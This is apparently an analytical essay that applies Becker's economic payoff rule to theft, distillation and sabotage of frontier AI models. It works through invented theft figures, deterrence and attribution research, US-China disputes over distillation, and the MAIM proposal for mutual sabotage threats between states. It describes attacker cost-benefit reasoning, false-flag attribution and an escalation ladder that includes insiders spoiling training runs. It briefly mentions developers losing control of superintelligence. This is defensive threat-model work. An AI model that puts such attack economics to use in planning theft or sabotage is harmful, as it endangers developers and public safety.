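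### The payoff rule

The method comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 (Becker, 1974). Becker argued that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. He thought criminals have much the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. He didn't assume that they know everything or calculate quickly.

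Applied to an AI system, an attack pays if

pV − C − qF > A

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is what the attempt costs him. The chance that somebody identifies and punishes him is q, and F is the penalty. A is what he would get from his best alternative. (Becker himself used p for the chance of conviction.) For theft, V is the value of the stolen weights or insights. For sabotage, it is whatever the victim's delay is worth to the saboteur.

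People tend to forget A, the value of the attacker's best alternative. An attacker who would gain from an attack may still not carry it out, because something else offers a larger gain. The defender therefore only has to make the attack worse than that alternative, even if the attacker would still gain from it.

### A theft in numbers

Suppose a company is considering stealing the weights of a rival's leading model. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The weights are worth 400 to the company, and it has a 0.2 chance of getting them. The attempt costs 10. The company has a 0.3 chance of being caught and punished, and the penalty is 50. It could instead distil the model, which would bring in 30 after costs and risks.

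| Change | pV − C − qF | Theft yields | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 − 10 − 15 | 55 | Steals |
| Penalty doubled to 100 | 80 − 10 − 30 | 40 | Steals |
| Chance of success halved to 0.1 | 40 − 10 − 15 | 15 | Distils |

Doubling the penalty would not stop the company from stealing, because the penalty would have to exceed about $133 million before distillation became more attractive. Halving the chance of success would be enough to stop the theft, but the company would then switch to distillation.

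The developer might then crack down on distillation. If that cut distillation's value to the company from 30 to 10, theft at 15 would again be the better choice, even though the weights were no easier to steal. To make the company give up both, the developer would have to make distillation worthless and also push the chance of a successful theft below about 6 percent, where theft yields nothing. A developer that tightens one defence should therefore recalculate the others.

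### Where the estimates come from

RAND's feasibility scores can't be used directly as p, because each covers only one step towards the weights, at a company with basic security. If a thief has a 0.8 chance of getting into the network, a 0.5 chance of reaching the weights from there and a 0.5 chance of then copying them out unstopped, p is 0.2. A developer can estimate p better by having testers attempt the whole route against its own defences.

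The cost of an attack includes staff, tools and, for a thief who wants to use the weights, the hardware to run them. AI is making some of the tools cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The cheapest zero-day in RAND's price range costs ten times as much, but the comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because Firefox's developers had already found these flaws and written the fixes. Cheaper tools would matter less to the company in the example than to an amateur, because halving C would raise the company's payoff only from 55 to 60.

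The hardware needed to run a large stolen model is hard to get cheaply. The open model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one configuration for running it lists 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The article draws on a Mozilla report, which says that most of those who hold the model can't run it. Someone who stole a leading closed model would probably have the same trouble. A government with its own data centres could absorb the cost, but a criminal group would have to rent chips from a company that might ask what they were for.

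The probability q is the product of three others. If the victim has a 0.8 chance of noticing the theft, investigators then have a 0.75 chance of tracing it, and a court or government then has a 0.5 chance of imposing a penalty, q is 0.3. For an intelligence officer who never leaves his own country, the third probability may be close to zero, however good the investigators are.

Becker converts penalties into money by asking what the offender would pay to avoid them. Prison costs people more when they could earn more outside it, so a skilled AI engineer has more to lose than most thieves. Linwei Ding's prison sentence and restitution seem small compared with the value of a leading model, but losing his career may have cost him more than either. For a company, the heaviest penalty could be losing access to chips or foreign customers.

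The alternative might be distillation, hiring the rival's staff or using a free open model. V and A must be measured from the same baseline. If V is the advantage over the best free model, A must also be measured against that model, or the estimate will make theft look better than it is.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

V is usually the hardest term to estimate, partly because it falls over time. The developer releases better models, and other developers catch up with the stolen one. Once a free model is just as good, a thief who wanted the weights for commercial use has little to gain from them.

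From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its researchers measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. In an analysis published in October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, so open models are not steadily closing the gap.

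Averages also hide large differences in how far open models lag. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, tracked open models up to December 2026 and found that most were two to six months behind closed ones at release. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days earlier, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

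Open-weight models seem to lag further behind frontier models in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI put this lag at six to seven months. That summer, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from an earlier range of six to ten. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that AISI considers the upper figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Those tests also leave out active defenders, which a real attacker would probably face.

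The usual estimates may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into seven or eight months. Developers also hold back some of their best models, and a thief who stole one of those would gain a longer lead than comparisons of released models show.

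In the theft example, suppose that each month's lead over free models is worth $100 million to the company. With a four-month lag, weights stolen on release day are worth $400 million. Six weeks later, they are worth $250 million and the theft yields $25 million, so the company would rather distil. With a six-month lag, it would still prefer theft three months after release. These comparisons assume that a distilled model keeps its value. If it lost value at the same rate as the stolen weights, the company could wait almost two months under the four-month lag before distillation became the better choice.

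RAND assumes an OC4 operation takes a year, far longer than any of these deadlines. An attacker that slow would do better to establish lasting access and copy whichever model is newest, preferably before its release, than to choose a model on its release day and then try to steal it. The developer still benefits from finding an intruder late, because this protects the next model even if the last one has already been stolen.

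Someone who planned to sell access to the stolen model would face falling prices too. Better and cheaper models cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in 36 months, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026). That is a halving roughly every six months. These are list prices, so what a criminal could charge might fall faster or more slowly.

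An intelligence service is less exposed to this. The stolen model does not become less capable with age, and the service has no customers to lose to a better model. It has reason to regret the expense only once a free model can do the same work. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, the leading open model for hacking in the summer of 2026 was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

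### Changing two numbers at once

An estimate of V could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and p is the number a developer can influence most. This table shows what the theft would yield for different values of V and p, with C, q and F as before. The company steals when the yield is above 30.

| | V = 200 | V = 400 | V = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | −15 | −5 | 15 |
| p = 0.1 | −5 | 15 | 55 |
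| p = 0.2 | 15 | 55 | 135 |

The company steals in three of the nine cases. Doubling the penalty would lower every figure by 15, but the company would still steal in all three. The doubled penalty would therefore do little to deter the company even if the estimates of V and p are far off, at least while q stays at 0.3.

The benefit of halving p is less certain. Halving p stops the theft if V is 400, or if V is 800 and p starts at 0.1. If V is 800 and p starts at 0.2, theft still yields 55 after the halving, so the company goes ahead. A developer that underestimates the value of its weights could therefore pay for a real improvement in security without deterring anyone, although only half as many attempts would succeed.

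### Certainty and severity

Under the payoff rule, doubling q has the same effect as doubling F, reducing the yield of theft from 55 to 40. Criminologists have found that the two do not deter equally in practice. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught, as distinct from the certainty of being punished, deters more than the severity of the punishment. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*, he reviewed research since the 1960s and found the evidence for certainty "far more convincing and consistent". NSI ranks the speed of punishment second and its severity last.

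Becker knew of this pattern and concluded from it that offenders, on the whole, must prefer risk. A 30 percent chance of losing $50 million and a 15 percent chance of losing $100 million both cost $15 million on average. Someone who prefers risk would rather face the second, so raising the chance of punishment would deter them more than raising the penalty by the same percentage.

Criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice. A hacker may have a fair idea of how many of his acquaintances have been arrested but no idea what the sentence is for stealing trade secrets, in which case making that sentence longer won't deter him.

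Paternoster and Iovanni also discuss the hypothesis that severity may work only when punishment is likely enough to be believed. The payoff rule has a similar effect because it multiplies the penalty F by its probability q. If q is 0.03, doubling the $50 million penalty costs the company only another $1.5 million on average. If q is 0.6, it costs another $30 million, which cuts the yield of theft from $40 million to $10 million and makes distillation the better choice. Harsher penalties could therefore be worth having only after detection has improved.

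The basic rule leaves out how soon punishment follows an attack. Ding made his first uploads in 2022, and the judge sentenced him in September 2026. A thief who discounts the future by 20 percent a year would treat a $50 million penalty four years away as if it were about $24 million today.

Most of this research concerns ordinary crime. Becker, for example, cited estimates for seven serious offences, such as burglary and car theft. The research is probably a reasonable guide to employees, who can be traced to a home address and have a career to lose. It is much less clear how well it applies to an intelligence service, whose government would protect its officers from arrest.

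### States and strategic gains

A state may want weights for military planning, or to keep a rival from getting too far ahead. Becker's rule can cover these motives, since he counts an offender's gain as "monetary plus psychic", but someone still has to estimate that gain in dollars. If a state valued the weights in the example at $4 billion and everything else stayed the same, the chance of success would have to fall below about 1.4 percent before the state turned to distillation. A penalty of $50 million, or even $500 million, would make little difference.

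An analyst can explain any attack after the event by supposing that V, the value of success to the attacker, was large enough. Analysts should therefore estimate V from evidence other than the attack itself, such as what the state already pays for similar advantages. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 billion for a top-priority operation. A government that spent that much on an operation with an even chance of success would have to value success at $2 billion or more.

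A state also risks more than money when it attacks. An intelligence service that uses its access to a network may lose that access, along with tools it needs elsewhere. If it would rather save them for a war, it may leave a developer alone even when the theft seems worth much more than it would spend. Outsiders will find these losses hard to estimate, but ignoring them would make states seem more willing to attack than they are.

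### When the person deciding isn't the one who pays

The people who make decisions in a company or government can have different interests from the organization. In the example, once the chance of success has been halved, the company would do better to distil. The head of its model team might still prefer theft, because he gets a promotion if it works, the company pays the fine if it fails, and he gets nothing if another department distils the model. He may therefore go ahead with a theft that is bad for his employer. Conversely, an engineer may refuse to carry out a theft that would pay the company well but might send him to prison.

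A threat model should therefore apply the rule separately to the person who would order the attack and the person who would carry it out. Suppose an insider would face a 0.3 chance of being caught and would pay up to $5 million to avoid the consequences. If he cares only about money, he will want a bribe of more than $1.5 million. A company expecting to gain $55 million could afford that. Raising his chance of being caught to 0.9 would raise his price to $4.5 million, which the company could still afford. Many employees would refuse at any price, but the threat of punishment may not deter the rest if the buyer is rich.

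### Very small probabilities

The rule is least reliable when p is tiny and V is enormous, which is how people often describe the theft of a leading model by a state. With V at $4 billion, the theft is worth $55 million if the chance of success is 2 percent and $15 million if it is 1 percent. The value of distillation lies between those two figures, so a difference of one percentage point in p decides whether theft or distillation is worth more to the attacker.

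Expert judgement of an attack's chance of success is too coarse to show whether the attack pays. RAND's lowest score covers every chance up to 20 percent. In the original example, with V at 400, a theft with a 20 percent chance of success yields 55 and one with a 1 percent chance loses 21, but both would get that score.

Testing narrows the estimate of p, the attack's chance of success, but only slowly. If testers make 50 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They would need about 300 failures without a success to show that it was below 1 percent, and a real attacker might use a method they never tried. A threat model should therefore include a range for p and show whether the attacker's best choice changes within it.

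The attacker doesn't know p either, and acts on his own guess. An overconfident thief may attack when the true odds are against him, so a negative payoff by the defender's estimate doesn't prove that nobody will try.

### What the defence is worth to the defender

The payoff rule can show how far p has to fall, but not whether the reduction is worth its price. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, approached the problem from the defender's side. They wrote the net benefit of spending an amount z on security as

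[v − S(z, v)]L − z

where v is the chance that an attack would succeed without the extra spending and S(z, v) is the chance that it would succeed with it. L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The expected loss before any extra spending is vL. Since each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, the defender should stop when the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

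Gordon and Loeb solved this for two families of curves linking spending to risk, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how effectively spending reduces risk. In both, the best amount to spend was never more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss. The best amount is often well below this ceiling. With β equal to 1, for instance, it is at most 25 percent.

Suppose the theft in the example would cost the developer $500 million and the company is certain to try. With a 0.2 chance of success, the expected loss is $100 million, so the developer should spend no more than about $37 million. If β is 1 and α is 0.04 per million dollars, the best amount to spend is $25 million, which halves the chance of success to 0.1 and the expected loss to $50 million. Spending another $25 million would reduce the expected loss by only about $17 million.

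Under the second family of curves, a defender may do best to spend nothing on protecting extremely exposed information, because protection costs too much for what it achieves. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its businesses, when so many people know about the sale that the news will probably get out anyway. An algorithmic insight that half the researchers in a field have already discussed informally may be a similar case.

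Gordon and Loeb derive the 37 percent rule by assuming a single threat of fixed likelihood, one period of time, no fixed costs, and a defender who cares only about average results. They exclude catastrophic losses and say that the model isn't meant for protecting national assets. A developer whose model, if stolen, could help someone build a weapon shouldn't use the rule to limit its security budget. It should also count harm to other people, which a company looking only at its own losses would leave out.

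Even for ordinary losses, the ceiling doesn't always hold. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians have since extended it to many other curves, but it fails on some. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found a curve that meets the original assumptions but for which the best amount to spend approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, that amount could come close to 100 percent. This happens when each extra dollar reduces the risk by almost as much as the last, until the risk is gone. Before using the ceiling, a developer would need to know which kind of curve describes its own defences, and Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume any of the original curves matches a real case.

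Willemson also notes that the model leaves out how security spending affects the attacker's costs. More generally, the model treats the threat as fixed, whereas a thief who follows the payoff rule will give up once theft becomes worse than his alternative. In the example, this happens when the chance of success falls below 13.75 percent, which the developer could achieve for about $12 million on the curve used above. If the thief then turned to distillation, and this cost the developer $40 million in lost business, the developer's total cost would be about $52 million. If the thief kept trying, as Gordon and Loeb assume, the developer's lowest possible total cost would be $75 million, made up of $25 million in spending and $50 million in expected losses.

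The cheaper plan, at $12 million, leaves almost no margin for error. Theft is then worth only about $1 million less to the company than distillation, so the company would steal the weights if V were 420 instead of 400. A cautious developer would spend more than $12 million, and how much more depends mainly on how far it trusts its estimate of what the weights are worth to the thief.

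## Deterring attackers through defence, punishment and attribution

Besides the attacker's best alternative, A, a defender can influence five terms in the payoff rule, pV − C − qF > A. A developer can change some of them alone, but it can do little about the penalty, F, because a company cannot lawfully retaliate against a thief or saboteur abroad. A state can bring charges, impose sanctions or attack in return.

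### What a developer can do and what takes a government

A developer has most control over p, the chance that an attack succeeds. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distilling its models, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. A suspension lowers p only while the users can't return under another name.

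The developer can also raise the attacker's costs, C. Anthropic attributed 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba. If identity checks had added $40 to the price of each, the operation would have cost another $1 million, which might deter a small reseller but would be unlikely to deter a company of Alibaba's size. Exposing an intruder's tools can raise costs more. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye points out that a victim who publishes the attacker's code lets everyone else fix the flaw it exploits. An expensive zero-day then becomes worthless, even if nobody learns who used it.

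Developers and governments can both reduce V, the value of what the attacker takes. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of their conversations with Claude, which makes its reasoning harder to extract in an orderly form. A distiller still gets answers, but they are less useful for training another model. A government can make stolen weights less valuable by restricting the chips a thief would need to run them.

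Raising q, the chance that somebody identifies and punishes the attacker, takes cooperation. A developer has its own logs, and other developers may have seen the same accounts. A government can add informants and intercepted communications.

A company can punish attackers by closing accounts, dismissing staff and suing. For anything more, it has to persuade a government to act, and that government has other interests in its relations with the attacker's country. Nye reports that trade officials resist adding cyber disputes to negotiations that are already difficult. Some companies also fear reprisals and find it cheaper to tolerate the theft.

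### Nye's four mechanisms

Nye defines deterrence broadly to include four mechanisms, which depend to different degrees on knowing who the attacker is. The AI examples here are illustrations.

| Mechanism | Why the attacker holds back | Must the victim know who he is? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | He expects retaliation | Yes | Sanctions on a company that steals weights |
| Denial | He expects to fail, or to spend too much | No | Limits on how fast data can leave a server |
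| Entanglement | The damage would hurt him too | No | A state spares a foreign cloud provider that its own companies use |
| Norms | He would lose standing with others | To some degree | A shared rule against attacking civilian data centres in peacetime |

Nye's example of entanglement is financial. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell some of the country's dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank replied that this would cost China a great deal, and the government sided with the bank. Nye expects China to show similar restraint about attacking the American power grid, but he doesn't expect it from North Korea, which has little trade to lose.

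Entanglement probably protects AI companies better against sabotage than against theft. The Atlantic Council, citing the Financial Times, writes that OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Those customers would suffer if somebody wrecked the service, whereas copying the model would leave the service running as before.

Nye thinks a taboo against attacking certain targets has better prospects than a ban on certain weapons, because a weapon and a harmless program may differ by only a single line of code. The United States proposed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and in 2015 a group of experts from UN member states backed this kind of restraint. Nye judged that these norms were still at an early stage. The 2026 strikes on data centres took place during wars, so they are poor evidence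 of whether states would follow a peacetime rule.

Nye also argues that attribution is a matter of degree, with three audiences. The victim's government wants to be fairly sure before it acts. The attacker knows what he did but not how much the other side can prove. The public may need convincing, which can mean exposing intelligence sources. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first withheld its evidence, and many technical experts doubted its account. Their doubts eased when a leak suggested that American spies had been inside North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed the source. A developer faces the same choice about whether to reveal its evidence of distillation, since distillers can learn what to change if it explains how it recognised their traffic.

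### The case for persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject much of this in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), and they developed their view further in 2021. Fischerkeller summarises the first article in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), where he contrasts networks with land and sea. Deterrence aims to keep opponents apart, but connected networks keep them in constant contact, and skilled operators can hide who they are.

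Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, accept that deterrence seems to work against cyberattacks destructive enough to count as armed attacks. They say it fails below that level, where a state can make many small gains that add up. Sanctions lose force as the target finds ways around them. By their account, North Korea made about $2 billion from cyber theft between 2016 and 2019, despite heavy sanctions. They accuse Nye of stretching the word "deterrence" to cover cases it doesn't fit.

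They want the United States to keep the initiative instead of relying on threats, by finding and closing its own weaknesses before others use them and by exploiting its adversaries' weaknesses. This thinking underlies US Cyber Command's doctrine of persistent engagement. Only the defensive half is lawful for a developer, which can search its own networks for intruders every day rather than wait for an alarm, but can't break into the intruders' networks.

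Critics mostly object to the offensive half. The Dutch research institute HCSS warns that persistent engagement is likely to provoke new kinds of retaliation and speed up the spread of offensive tools. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of the pair's later book with Emily Goldman, praises the book's analysis of how states compete online but considers its policy advice the weak part.

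Nye's reply was milder. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, he describes persistent engagement as a way to reinforce deterrence, because it raises the adversary's costs. This fits the payoff rule, since disruption that raises C or lowers p makes an attack less attractive whether or not it is called deterrence. The two sides also agree more than their titles suggest. Nye quotes the scholar Jon Lindsay's view that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else." They still disagree about whether a state should wait for somebody to cross a line before it acts. The steady growth in intrusions is some evidence against waiting, though nobody knows how many there would have been without any deterrent threats.

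### How one attacker gives cover to another

The payoff rule multiplies the penalty by the chance of correct attribution, which treats each attacker separately. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows why this can mislead when several attackers are under suspicion at once.

In one model of deterrence, at most one of several possible attackers gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all the available evidence, such as the servers involved and the style of the code. The signal may be a false alarm, fail to reveal a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker.

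The defender next works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty. This depends on the evidence and also on how often each suspect attacks. If β is the probability that a given suspect did it, and y is what the defender gains from punishing the guilty party, the defender retaliates against him when

y > 1 − β

where the cost of punishing an innocent party is set at 1. A defender with a y of 0.25 therefore has to be more than 75 percent sure. The attacker makes a similar comparison. He attacks if his gain is greater than the amount by which attacking raises his chance of suffering retaliation, with the cost of retaliation also set at 1.

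Suppose a piece of evidence fits two intelligence services equally well. If both attack equally often and false alarms are impossible, each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. If only the first then triples its attacks, the chance that the second is guilty falls to 25 percent. The second then has less reason to fear retaliation, so it attacks more as well. Baliga and colleagues prove that whenever one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and some may attack more.

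A government that watches only its worst enemies makes attacks easier for everyone else. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky make this criticism of American policy towards China and Russia in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*. The same could happen with distillation. US agencies have publicly named six Chinese firms, so a distiller in another country who buys access from the same resellers might reasonably expect investigators to blame one of the six.

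An attacker can also deliberately make an attack look like someone else's. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, an attacker gains most by imitating those that attack often and are easy to recognise, because the defender readily believes evidence against such attackers.

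### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues give an example with invented numbers in which Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran's y is 0.25. The table gives the chance of each signal after an attack, before and after Iran improves its detection.

| Attacker | Iran sees nothing | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
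| Israel, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. Neither of them attacks when it has little to gain. Signal 1 makes Iran 76 percent sure that Israel is responsible, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. Signal 2 makes Iran certain that Saudi Arabia is responsible.

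Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, signal 2 would make Iran only 38 percent sure that Saudi Arabia was responsible, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which now attacks at every opportunity. This lowers Iran's confidence that signal 1 means Israel to 62 percent, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well. Both countries then attack whenever they can, even though Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

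Even a clue that never points to the wrong attacker can lead to more attacks. In a second example, the United States has one suspect, North Korea, and learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Koreans use, though it finds the code in only a quarter of their attacks. When the code is missing, American officials give the other evidence less weight, because a real North Korean attack might have contained it. North Korea's attack rate rises from 25 to 33 percent as a result.

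However, better evidence usually strengthens deterrence. In the model, reducing false alarms always does. Detecting more attacks also does, provided the defender attributes the additional attacks correctly or attributes attacks as accurately as before. A developer that installs a monitor to catch more distillation should therefore ask whether it can tell one reseller's customers from another's, because if it can't, the extra alerts may make a government less willing to punish anybody.

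Baliga and colleagues find that, for deterrence alone, missing an attack altogether is better than detecting it without enough evidence to retaliate. Their model leaves out the main reason for having alarms, which is to get the intruder out, so the result does not justify turning them off.

The defender can deter more attacks by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation, since after an attack it is often tempted not to retaliate. The best policy directs extra punishment at attackers who are easy to identify or close to giving up, who may not be the most aggressive ones, but it may be milder when the evidence is ambiguous. In the model, giving the defender a more severe penalty always reduces attacks, but adding a weaker one can increase them, because a defender who isn't sure may choose the weaker penalty when it would otherwise have used the severe one.

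### Indictments and the 2015 agreement

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies to steal their secrets. None was likely to stand trial, and China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015 American officials signalled that sanctions might follow. When Presidents Obama and Xi met that September, they agreed that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking to gain an economic advantage, or knowingly support anyone who did. China had previously refused to distinguish commercial spying from other kinds.

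Nye credits public naming and the threat of sanctions with changing China's stated policy, and "perhaps its behavior as well". Reported Chinese hacking of American companies did fall, but the American security company FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. If that date is right, the agreement can't have started the decline, though the indictments of May 2014 could have contributed to it. FireEye gave several causes, including Xi's military reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hacking groups and American pressure.

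The theft also continued. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men over a hacking campaign. The prosecutors said the men had acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security and that the campaign had continued into 2018. Some of the earlier decline may therefore have been a shift from army units to hackers who were harder to spot. Optimists cited by Nye argue that the agreement at least set a clear standard to which other governments can hold China.

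More broadly, indictments have a poor record of deterring attackers. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite a study by Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer, who found that criminal charges did not appear to have serious enough consequences for foreign hackers to make them stop. John Demers, who had run the Justice Department's national security division, acknowledged that indictments had done little to deter Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The department hopes the consequences will build up over time.

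### American penalties for AI theft and distillation

The US government has made many threats over AI theft but has imposed few penalties specifically for it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. In June 2026 a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models, but the department lifted the restrictions within weeks.

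The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the accusation against Moonshot in July 2026. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reports Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3's performance came from original design changes. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American technology, would be "on the table". China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures against any action that caused it substantive harm.

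American officials had also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment. After US agencies issued their joint advisory in September, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

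As of mid-October, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. The State Department did sanction Linwei Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, that month, but Zhisuan was a small target and a jury had already convicted Ding of theft. Sanctions on Moonshot or Alibaba would rest on evidence that no court has tested, and China would be more likely to retaliate.

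Baliga and colleagues studied a different problem, because they assume that a defender who knows the culprit always gains something by punishing him. American officials say they know who is responsible, so the downsides of acting seem to be holding them back, and better attribution won't reduce those.

Bessent's threat was also vague. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and he reserved penalties for covert, "industrial-scale" distillation that amounts to theft. A company can't tell from this whether 100,000 exchanges would be too many, or ten million. The volume of alleged distillation didn't fall after the first public accusations. Anthropic attributed nearly seven times as many exchanges to Moonshot between May and July as it had in its February disclosure, though it may have become better at detecting them. Almost all of the later period came before Bessent's threat, so the rise is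 evidence about the effect of public accusations rather than sanctions.

On 16 November the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. This could slow Chinese AI developers considerably. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But a restriction on the whole country has two faults as a deterrent to distillation. A company that stops distilling still gets no chips, so the restriction gives it no reason to stop. And because distillation produces useful models with less computing power, a shortage of chips makes it more valuable.

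### How deterrence fails

The easiest failure of deterrence to recognise is a threat that nobody carries out. In the early 2000s, intruders stole flight-planning software and helicopter specifications from American military networks in a campaign later called Titan Rain. American leaders usually promise fierce retaliation for foreign attacks, but this time the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to uncertainty about the culprit. Fischerkeller and Harknett put more of the blame on vague wording. For years American officials have said that they would respond at a time and in a manner of their choosing, and opponents tend to think such phrases are a bluff. A Chinese general reportedly told one American analyst that the United States had "great capabilities, no will".

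Blaming the wrong party can be worse than doing nothing. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, investigators traced intrusions into Pentagon networks to Abu Dhabi and suspected Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it discovered that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase until the Justice Department identified a criminal gang in 2015. Retaliation in either case would have punished a government for something it hadn't done and given it less reason to refrain from attacks in future.

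Displacement is harder to recognise because it can look like success. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The Atlantic Council points out that a Chinese parent company on a Pentagon blacklist can still legally obtain AI services through a subsidiary in Singapore. A developer that closes thousands of fraudulent accounts and sees no new ones should check whether similar requests are now coming from resellers or foreign subsidiaries.

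## Threats of sabotage between states competing over advanced AI

A threat of sabotage can itself be a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will keep one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable any project that comes too close to it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

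A leading developer would be the target of such a threat, even though the threat is between governments. The developer therefore has to judge when a foreign government would act on it, and whether its own security measures make an attack more or less likely.

### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that had it alone could invent new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that nobody could close. The developer might also lose control of what it built. A rival government would be in danger either way, so it would have reason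 to act before the project is finished.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that a rival state also has the means to sabotage an AI project. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

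*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation in which governments begin with espionage. They then move to covert sabotage, such as having an insider spoil a training run, and next to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply. The last two steps are physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to stop before the next.

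The proposal also includes measures to limit escalation. States would tell one another which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond to them. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance. Inspections would help states distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

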